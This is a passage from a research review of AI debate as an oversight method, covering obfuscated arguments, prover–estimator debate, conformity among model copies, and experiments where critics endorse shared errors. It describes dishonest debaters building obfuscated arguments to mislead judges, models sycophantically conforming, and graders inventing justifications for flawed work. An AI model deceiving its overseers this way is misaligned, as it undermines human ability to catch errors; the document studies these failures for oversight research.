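Barnes and Christiano call a long argument "obfuscated" if it has a flaw that neither debater can locate. Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test proves that the number is composite, meaning that it has smaller prime factors, but does not reveal them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range until it found a factor. The prime-counting game uses the same halving method, but there the theorem assumes Bob has all the computing power he needs.

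The honest debater can only reply that some step must be wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about a sound proof that the number is composite. The judge cannot easily tell the two cases apart, because almost every step anyone checks is right. A judge who always sided with the doubter would reject many sound arguments too.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by results with human debaters on physics questions, where a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question studied. The debater picks a plausible claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the claims together can support almost any conclusion. Some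 of them are false, but the debater does not know which.

They concluded that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small relative to the computation used in training or that would stay correct despite a few flaws. A copy acting as critic can therefore have a detection rate close to zero even when it does not believe the answer.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the proposer to write out every step in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this record may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The alternative is to split the problem into smaller and smaller parts and let the debaters explore one path, but natural ways of doing so bring back obfuscated arguments. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the difficulty is that the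 dishonest side can, with little effort, force the honest side to solve a much harder problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 as a way round this. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The estimator never has to find the flaw. In the RSA example, it could give each half of the claim a probability of about 50%. To win, the prover would have to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction, which it cannot do reliably without knowing something about where the factors are.

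The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the overall answer. An argument backed by several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long proof in which every step is essential may not be. If it isn't, an honest prover might be unable to win with it. Some researchers therefore doubt that the protocol has removed the original problem.

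The protocol also does little about a false belief that both copies hold confidently. If the estimator assigns a 99% probability to a false part, a prover with the same weights probably agrees, and the debate moves on to another part or ends. Prover–estimator debate can help only if a copy already suspects the flaw.

### Exploration and convergence

In 2025, researchers combined these conditions in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has learned to be honest through debate. A developer would have to defend four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that some errors are acceptable in that use.

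*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the argument requires a trustworthy reward and assumptions about exploration, convergence and obfuscated arguments. Exploration means that training tries enough different moves to discover the good ones. In the game above, the critic must sometimes produce the refutation and the proposer must sometimes give the true answer for training to reward those moves. Convergence means that training settles near an equilibrium instead of cycling through skills that the model gains and then forgets.

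Neither assumption follows from opposing the rewards. A developer might increase exploration by sampling more critiques or varying the prompts, but would still need evidence that the results included the missing refutation. The case is less demanding because it claims that the agent's use can tolerate some errors. A few shared errors about minor facts would not undermine it, but a single one that led to a dangerous decision might.

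### Learning from verdicts alone

Most of this theory describes debaters that already know which arguments the judge will accept. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that have to learn this. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each one, the proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, the two sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict, which is the only feedback the debaters get because they are never told the true answer.

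Suppose each debater tries to minimise the number of verdicts it loses in the worst case. For the critic, the worst case is a proposer that is always right and always has an argument no reply can beat. The critic then loses every round whatever it does, so every critic is optimal by this standard, including one that always supports the proposer.

Lechner and colleagues show the damage with a single question that has two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument makes the judge rule correctly whatever the critic replies, while with the other, the critic's reply determines the verdict. The proposer has no information about which argument is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses.

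A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that leaves the verdict to the critic. If the critic always supports the proposer, a proposer that starts this way never loses and keeps repeating the wrong answer. The expected number of wrong answers over *T* rounds is therefore at least *T*/4, even though the proposer's expected number of losses is at most 1.5. If the critic always opposes the proposer, the expected number of wrong answers is also at most 1.5. A critic that shares the proposer's error would behave like the supportive critic, and the proposer's few losses would not alert the developer to the wrong answers.

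Lechner and colleagues propose that debaters minimise regret instead. The proposer's regret is the number of rounds it lost. The critic's regret is the number of rounds it lost, minus the rounds in which the proposer gave the true answer with an unbeatable argument. One debater loses each round, so the two regrets add up to the number of rounds without such an argument. All wrong answers occur in those rounds, so the number of wrong answers cannot exceed the sum of the regrets.

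The result is mainly a warning about worst-case guarantees and does not show that the usual debate reward fails. The number subtracted in each round depends on what the proposer did, so it does not change the critic's best reply. In this example, a critic that maximised its average reward against a real proposer would learn to oppose the wrong answer, as long as it sometimes tried opposing it.

Minimising regret is not always enough either. In another example, opposing debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Most questions in that example have obvious answers, but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will find decisive, so even a truthful proposer may lose half of those rounds. These losses make the worst-case standard so lax that a proposer can meet it while repeatedly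 getting an easy question wrong.

The cooperating debaters plan their arguments together so that the verdicts help them avoid wrong answers, not to reach consensus. A developer could not easily reward that goal, because counting the mistakes requires knowing the true answers.

A few wrong verdicts from the judge can also cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner would make *d* mistakes with a faultless judge. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner's mistakes grow in proportion to *k* times *d*, even when the debaters cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from *k* corrupted ones, mistakes grow much more slowly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest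 debaters win. Using several different judges may reduce that risk.

### Echo chambers

The best-known theoretical result on the other side is about consensus discussion. Estornell and Liu (2024) showed that similar models can settle on the view most of them already hold, even if it is a misconception from their shared training data. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites this result as evidence of one way discussion among models can fail.

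Suppose a model favours a misconception by two to one, and each matching answer it reads from another copy doubles the odds. After three matching answers, the odds are sixteen to one, and the model's confidence has risen from 67% to 94%. The other copies had the same leaning for the same reason, so their answers contained no new evidence.

Experiments show a similar effect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared discussion with reflection in groups of three agents. For all three models tested, the share of questions that every agent got wrong was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with discussion than with reflection. Discussion improved little on a majority vote of the agents' first answers.

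The study also estimated how many independent voters a group of three agents was equivalent to. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, this number is 3/(1 + 2ρ). It is 3 when the errors are independent, 1.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. Repeated discussion left little independence in any of the groups.

When a judge rewards winning, the critic is no longer under direct pressure to conform, because it can gain by attacking the proposer's answer even if it would have given the same answer itself. But it still has its initial leaning toward that answer, and reading a fluent solution may also make a flaw harder to find, even when the critic is looking for one.

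*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses two agents who try to convince a judge, and includes an adversarial version in which their goals are opposed. In this analysis, debate helps agents that initially disagree if both can justify their positions well enough and each is more persuasive when defending the right answer. If both start with the same wrong answer, giving one the role of critic can create an opponent, but that opponent must still argue persuasively for something it did not initially believe.

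### Debate as a search for coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of how a model can improve without outside feedback. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all of them together. A set is coherent if each answer is easy to predict from the others.

The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In one example, 30% of the probability goes to using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest is split equally among four other pairs of sauces. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, even though mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries.

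Qiu and colleagues describe debate as an exact instance of a search for coherence. One copy explains why a claim is true and another explains why it is false. Each then repeatedly rewrites its argument after reading the other's latest version. Under certain conditions, the frequency of each pair of arguments becomes proportional to the pair's joint probability raised to a power the experimenter chooses. A high power concentrates the search on the most coherent pairs.

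The procedure has no judge, no verdict and no reward for winning, so the theorem does not describe debate training. The two theories can predict opposite changes. Suppose that, after reading a false argument, the model gives a vague objection with probability 0.95 and the real refutation with probability 0.05. If the search for coherence squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the probability of the refutation falls to about 0.003.

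A reward for winning has the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under a standard form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. With the critic's rewards from the game above (0.2 for the vague objection and 0.8 for the refutation) and a penalty weight of 0.2, the odds of the refutation rise by a factor of about 20, which raises its probability from 5% to about 51%.

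This calculation gives the best policy under the penalty, but training may not reach it. If the refutation started with a probability of one in a million, the same factor would raise it to only about twenty in a million, and a training run might never sample it.

Making a model's answers more consistent with one another can still remove some errors without any reward. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school-level mathematics problems, using its answers to some of the problems as examples for the others. In the best of four settings, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. This method is more likely to correct an error that clashes with many of the model's other answers than one that fits them.

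In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions. It eventually answered the scientific questions in an emotional style, describing photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The answers became more alike, which is a form of coherence, but this did not make them more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues accept that the search can settle on answers that are coherent but false. They expect a pretrained model's knowledge to make most such answers unlikely, because they would contradict its training data. They require the true set of answers to be more coherent, by the model's estimate, than a typical set the model would produce. This condition could fail on a topic where a misconception is widespread, because the training data would support the misconception and many of the statements that fit with it.

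## Which copy argues against an answer both believe

The games in these proofs require one debater to object. In practice, when both copies believe the same wrong answer, whether either argues against it depends on the rules of the exchange. Researchers have used four arrangements: consensus discussion, debate where each copy chooses its own answer, debate with assigned sides, and a proposer with a critic.

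The earlier example of a model that has wrongly learned that 9 is prime shows how they differ. Suppose that a copy answering alone wrongly counts nine primes up to 20 in 90% of its attempts. In the other 10%, it happens to try dividing 9 by 3 and correctly counts eight.

### Copies that discuss until they agree

If ten copies discuss the question, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them starts with the answer "eight". But that copy will usually face eight or nine others that argue for "nine", and it gains nothing by keeping its answer.

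Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran discussions like this among ten copies of one model, and repeated the experiment with three small open models in all. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school-level word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. Each copy first answered alone. In the second and third rounds, it read the other nine copies' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence, then answered again. The group's answer was the most common one after the third round. In a control called isolated self-correction, copies revised their answers over the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier work.

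The conformity rate below is how often a copy adopted the answer that had been most common among its peers in the previous round.

| Questions and model | Conformity rate | Accuracy after discussion | Accuracy after isolated self-correction | At least one discussing copy was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 26.5% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
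| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 80.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 69.3% |

Discussion was less accurate than isolated self-correction in all six comparisons, and it used more than twice as much text. The accuracy gap was statistically significant for Ministral on both sets and for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, but not for Llama on either. In another control, copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, and Qwen did better on GSM-Hard this way (63.2%) than when it read its peers' work on the actual problem.

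The conformity rates probably overstate how much the copies influenced one another, because copies of one model tend to agree anyway. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 81.7% of the Qwen copies gave the same answer after isolated self-correction, compared with 90.1% after discussion. Conformity was also not the only problem, since Ministral had the lowest conformity rate on GSM-Hard but lost the most accuracy. Its copies abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' work, often without switching to the majority's answer.

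The last column of the table separates failures where at least one copy had the right answer from failures where none did. On MMLU-Hard, at least one Llama copy found the right answer to 69.3% of the questions, but the group chose it for only 45.0%. A better way of choosing between the copies' answers could have recovered some of the difference, though with four options and ten copies, some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the group failed to choose a right answer that a copy had found on only 5.7% of the questions, while on 35.5% no copy had found one.

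*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) covers only questions on which the copies initially disagreed and at least one was right. It tested larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, on general-knowledge and commonsense questions. Without a judge, two copies of the same model failed to agree on the right answer in 62–86% of these cases. When a judge decided, it chose the wrong answer in 37–46% of them. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the first also counts pairs that never reached agreement. Choosing at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail 50% of the time, so the judge did only 4–13 percentage points better than chance.

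Yao and colleagues attribute much of the failure to sycophancy, or excessive agreement. They wrote prompts for eight levels of it, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. In debates without a judge, groups of only peacemakers did worst, and groups that mixed the two types did best. A troublemaker prompt could help the copy that answered "eight" keep its answer. But if every copy has counted nine primes, a prompt to disagree when there is good reason may change nothing, because none of them has detected the error.

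### Debaters who choose their own answers

A reward for winning removes the incentive to agree, but two copies can still start with the same answer. In the prime example, both debaters choose "nine" 81% of the time, both choose "eight" 1% of the time, and they choose different answers the other 18%.

Wells and colleagues met this problem while designing their training runs on competition mathematics, because they did not want to assign positions. The two debaters often presented essentially the same solution. If the rules allowed them to agree, they did. Otherwise they argued about trivia, because one of them still had to win. In the example about primes, one debater might complain that the other had not explained why 1 is not a prime, while both lists wrongly included 9.

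A debate like this teaches the model nothing about the answer. One debater wins with "nine" and the other loses with it, so the rewards for that answer cancel out. The model is rewarded only for whatever distinguished the winner, such as a tidier explanation.

Debates in which the copies give different answers can still correct the error. Suppose each copy answers "nine" 90% of the time and "eight" 10% of the time. The judge chooses "eight" 70% of the time when the answers differ, and picks a winner at random when they match. A debater that answers "eight" wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 68% of its debates. One that answers "nine" wins 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 48%. Training would therefore make "eight" more common, even though the copies disagree in only 18% of debates. If the model never answered "eight", the copies would never disagree and training would not correct the error.

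The judge can also influence which answer the debaters choose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the questions were reworded. They then asked each model which side it would prefer to defend. When the prompt described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model's view, the models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. If a debater expects the judge to believe that 9 is prime, it may choose "nine" even if it would otherwise answer correctly.

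### Assigned sides

Now suppose the rules assign "eight" to one debater and "nine" to the other. One copy has to defend "eight" even though it would have answered "nine". The assignment also gives that copy a clue. It had listed nine primes, so if "eight" is right, one number on the list isn't prime. If it checks each number for factors, it will soon find that 9 isn't prime.

The same copy could instead argue that 2 is not a prime because it is even, which also reduces the count to eight. The judge might then reach the right verdict for a false reason, and training would reward the false argument. Assigning sides ensures that one copy defends the true answer, but it doesn't ensure that either copy finds the actual mistake.

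They ensure even that much only if the true answer is one of the options. If the options were "nine" and "seven", one copy would attack "nine" to defend "seven", which is also wrong. It might still point out that 9 is not a prime, but it would need a second, false objection to reach seven.

In most early debate experiments with language models, researchers assigned the sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) had two copies of a model debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and both could support their case with quotations that a program checked against the story. With GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help.

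This was a favourable setting for debate. The experimenters kept only questions that every careful human reader had answered correctly, and the debaters could read the whole story. The copy assigned the correct answer therefore had evidence to quote, and probably seldom believed the wrong answer itself. Khan and colleagues had less success when GPT-4 was both debater and judge and neither role had extra information. On nine of ten sets of questions, debate was less accurate than the best method that used a single copy. On the harder science questions of GPQA, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue persuasively for the answers they were assigned.

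*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a shared error. In its "open debate" setup, one copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the answer the model gave when asked directly, and the other copy defended the alternative. Every question had two options, one of them correct. The model's own choice was wrong on 12% of the questions about a text the judge could not see, 16% of the other text questions and 29% of the questions with images. In these cases, one copy argued for the correct answer even though the model had chosen the wrong one.

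Judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often in open debate than when they heard from a consultant, a model that defends its own choice unopposed. However, they also rejected more of its correct choices, which were far more common. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were less accurate in open debate than with a consultant. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate in both settings, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate. The opponent did expose errors, but part of the effect may have been that judges became more sceptical of the model whether it was right or wrong.

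Both of these studies used models that are now old, and they tested whether debate helps a judge without training the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is more recent and uses the same arrangement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with one defending a true statement about it and the other a false one. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, whereas a single consultant did not improve their accuracy.

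### Arguing for an answer that the model thinks is false

A copy may not defend the side it is assigned. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, probably because their earlier training had encouraged honesty. On many sets of questions, changing the prompt did not stop them from conceding. The stories worked better because a long text usually contains a quotation that seems to support the wrong answer.

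Concessions make debate look better than it is. A copy concedes when it believes its assigned answer is wrong, so concessions lead the judge to the right answer only when that belief is correct. In the prime example, the copy assigned to defend "eight" would admit that there are nine primes, and the judge would have a confession that supports the error. Khan and colleagues therefore warn that high accuracy achieved through concessions is worthless when the model does not know the right answer.

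The debaters in the Claude Opus 4.5 experiment had to keep their arguments consistent for a similar reason. The researchers expected that models trained to be truthful might otherwise use ambiguous wording to drift towards a shared position while appearing to disagree.

Even a copy that keeps arguing against an answer it believes may argue less well. Carro and colleagues tested this in the debates that followed their survey of the models' views. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time. The experimenters then computed Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. All four models had a higher rating when they defended the side they had favoured in the survey. They also won more often on that side when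 they argued without an opponent.

A second comparison gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat read unlabeled pairs of arguments that one model had written about the same question, one for that model's own view and one against it. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and to attack the opponent's case more directly. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI systems.

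The judge's own opinions may explain both results. When the same question came up in repeated debates, Haiku chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. If it shared many of the debaters' views, the side they believed in would win more often even when they argued it less well. The experiment also used pairs of different models, and its questions had no agreed right answers, so it does not directly measure how two copies would handle a factual error.

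If the advantage does come from belief, the copy defending what the model believes would argue better, which would help the judge when the belief is true and mislead the judge when it is false. Khan and colleagues found such an advantage for correct answers, and it grew as the debaters became more persuasive. The open debates also fit this pattern, since judges were less accurate when the model's own choice was wrong. But those questions were probably also harder, which could produce the same result.

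### A proposer and a critic

A critic doesn't need its own answer. If the proposer claims that there are nine primes, the critic can object that 9 is not prime, because it is three times three, without working out the correct total. So this arrangement also works when nobody has a list of possible answers. Wells and colleagues adopted it because it produces disagreement by design.

A copy assigned to be the critic does not always object. Many critics have instructions to confirm a solution they find correct, and a copy that follows them will confirm "nine" if it also believes 9 is prime. But if the critic's reward is the share of votes that the proposer loses, it gets nothing for a confirmation that convinces the judge and 0.125 for an objection that wins one vote in eight. Training should therefore teach the critic to object even to answers it believes, including correct ones.

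The critic also has less information than a debater with an assigned answer. A copy that must defend "eight" can infer how the total has to change, while the critic can infer only that an objection might win. It has to choose what to check, and if it checks only the numbers above 10, it will miss the error.

### What each arrangement can expose

The table shows what happens when both copies would initially answer "nine".

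| Arrangement | Who argues against "nine"? | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus discussion | Nobody, unless a copy changes its mind | Mainly slips that most copies do not repeat |
| Free choice of answers | Nobody | Errors that the model makes only some of the time |
| Assigned sides | The copy that has to defend the other answer | Errors on questions where the list includes the truth |
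| Proposer and critic | The critic, if its instructions or reward make it object | Errors whose flaw the critic can find, with or without a list |

Assigning sides gives the strongest guarantee against a shared error, but it is hard to use for training. When only one of the two answers is true, half of the speeches defend the false one, so the reward for winning trains the model to argue persuasively for claims it may know to be false. Wells and colleagues point out that this breaks a principle of the 2018 proposal, under which no debater is forced to lie. Assigning sides also doesn't improve the model's first answer, which is the purpose of the training, because the debaters never choose their own answers.

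Assigning sides is also harder in open-ended research work, such as interpreting results or designing experiments, where nobody can write down two options and know that one is right. Wells and colleagues hope to use debate for this kind of work. A developer could build a list of answers from the model's own attempts, but a shared error is likely to fill that list with wrong ones. If the model finds the right answer once in a hundred attempts, a list built from twenty attempts will omit it 82% of the time, and both copies will then be assigned wrong answers to defend.

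## Whether the critic finds the flaw and the judge accepts it

Without a list of possible answers to assign to debaters, a developer has to rely on a critic, which must find the flaw with no rival answer to guide it. The critic is a copy of the model that made the mistake, so it can succeed only if it notices something when checking a solution that it missed when writing one. The judge must then accept the objection, which is less likely if the judge makes the same mistake.

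### How checking differs from solving

Suppose a proposer plans a delivery route through twenty towns and states its length. A critic can check the length by adding up the distances, which is far easier than planning the route. But if the proposer also claims that no route is shorter, a critic that doubts this may have to look for a shorter one, which is the original problem again. The generator–verifier gap therefore depends on the kind of claim.

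The critic's different prompt may also help. A model bases each word on the text so far, so while writing a solution it may build on an early mistake instead of correcting it. The critic is given the finished solution as someone else's work, which may make the mistake easier to spot.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from an outside source, such as a user. Most models corrected the error far less often in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average shortfall across fourteen open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. A critic receives the solution as outside text by default, which should help it catch such errors. This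 will not help with an error that the model would also accept from an outside source.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on their own solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. Each model judged its steps one by one, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. If a model had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

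This advantage may shrink as models improve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well 21 models checked their own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated models. Models better at solving problems were more likely to approve a wrong solution if they or a related model had written it. Strong reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, gained almost nothing from checking their own work and gained the most from being checked by unrelated models. One suggested explanation is that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. If so, the errors left in their answers have survived one check by the same model. This would fit Althoubi's finding that reasoning leaves fewer errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

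### Checking by solving the problem again

A critic can check a solution by reading each step, or it can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Comparing answers works well for accidental errors but fails for shared ones, because the two wrong answers match.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found that reasoning models rely heavily on the final answer when they check a solution. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and kept the final answer but damaged the reasoning by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or substituting a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing a flaw.

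Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and noticed at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. For flawed solutions with right answers, the share fell to between 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. The 195 human participants, who worked on an easier set, solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

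In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Sun and colleagues call this forced rationalisation, in which a model notices something odd and then invents a justification for it. In other cases, the models missed the flaw, often after solving the problem and confirming that the answers matched.

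Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer caused these verdicts by changing the internal activations of four open models. They took flawed solutions that a model had approved and replaced its activations for the final answer with those from a version whose answer was off by one. The solution steps stayed the same, but the models reversed between 52% and 86% of their verdicts.

The near-perfect detection of wrong answers is limited evidence that debate would expose shared errors. The models could solve almost all of these problems, so they usually had the right answer to compare with the wrong one. With a shared error, the critic would have the same wrong answer as the proposer, and the match might lead it to excuse a faulty step. Sun and colleagues did not test this case or reward the graders for finding flaws. Some of the flaws were also subtle, since the human participants did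 little better than chance when a step was missing.

### Proposers and critics on code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to measuring which errors a copy can catch. Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic, with a weaker model from the same developer as the judge. They tested three such pairings on 976 competitive-programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They tested two more on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it exactly to a new grid.

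The proposer wrote an answer. The critic read it, chose to agree or disagree, and explained why. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden evidence to reveal.

The prompts for the programming problems called the exchange "collaborative". The proposer and critic could both win if the answer was right and the critic agreed, but the critic lost if it rejected a right answer. The exchange was therefore not zero-sum, unlike the game in the 2018 proposal. The experiment involved no training.

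The table gives the results for each pairing. The two shares in the middle are calculated from the published counts of the critics' decisions. The last column compares debate with an unopposed consultant.

| Debaters and judge | Solve rate | Accuracy as critic | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Right answers the critic rejected | Judge's gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% | 91% | 22% | 1% | +14.0 |
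| Claude Opus 4.6, judge Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% | 78% | 51% | 3% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 89% | 27% | 5% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judge gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 80% | 53% | 4% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 76% | 37% | 16% | −0.2 |

The models were right on about 60–74% of the problems when solving them and on 76–91% when checking the solutions. A critic that approved every answer would be right as often as the proposer, so the increase comes entirely from the critic's rejections. It equals the share of all answers that the critic correctly rejected minus the share it wrongly rejected. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these shares were 29.2% and 0.8%, a gain of about 28 points.

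The judge's gain is in macro-F1, the unweighted average of two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score combines the share of those answers that the judge identified with how often it was correct when it gave that verdict. A judge that approved everything would score badly even if most of the answers were right.

### The errors that critics endorsed

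The critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, even though they could inspect the whole solution. These rates are the best available estimates of how often a copy misses its own model's errors on such tasks, but they do not measure the detection rate exactly. Wrong endorsements outnumbered wrong objections in every pairing.

Each answer received only one critique, so the figures don't distinguish errors that a critic always misses from errors that it sometimes catches. A critic is also counted as correct when it rejects a wrong answer for the wrong reason. A critic that could win only by objecting might have caught more errors, though it would probably also have made more false objections.

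To learn why the critics made mistakes, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label a large set of transcripts. Critics that endorsed a wrong answer had adopted the proposer's framing in 85–100% of the reviewed cases. On a puzzle, for instance, the critic might accept the proposer's rule and check that the grid followed it, without testing the rule against all the examples. When the critics were right, they had almost always worked through the problem themselves. No human checked these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

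If the labels are broadly right, some of these errors were not determined by the model's weights. The critic might have found a better rule if it had studied the examples before reading the proposer's answer. But a critic that solves the problem first may reach the same wrong answer and take the match as confirmation.

The false objections had other causes. In one puzzle, the Opus critic derived the correct grid, then misread a 6 in the proposer's identical grid as a 7 and objected. It repeated the objection after the proposer quoted the row. In one programming problem, the Qwen critic simulated a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program would fail.

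Critics wrongly rejected 0.8–1.7% of all answers on the puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily look plausible to a judge that cannot run it. It is harder to invent a puzzle rule that fits several worked examples. But the models differed between the two tasks, so the task may not explain all of the difference.

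### What the judge did with the critique

Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairings. It made no clear difference in the other two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3–5 points there. Elasky and colleagues attribute this difference to two conditions. The critic has to classify answers better than a judge that sees only the problem and the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. Five pairings are too few to tell which condition matters more, or whether both merely reflect more capable models.

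In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, whose subtree sizes added up to a given target. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only targets below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, which all worked, and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested a new input with an impossible target and saw that the program accepted it.

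In a gpt-oss debate, by contrast, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input as a problem, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

Among the correct verdicts that Claude Opus reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own check in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For the weaker Qwen judge, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The critique seems to have replaced these judges' own checking. The judges in the three successful pairings still did their own checks in 91–100% of the correct verdicts when a critic was present.

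Two copies of a larger model can also be worse at finding its errors than a smaller model working alone. The gpt-oss-20B judge, reading only the problem and the answer, endorsed a wrong answer on 13.0% of the problems, while the gpt-oss-120B critic did so on 17.3%. The two wrongly rejected right answers about equally often. The larger model may have been more easily convinced by its own work, but the prompts could also explain the difference. The judge was prompted to check more sceptically than the critic was, and it did worse with a simpler prompt.

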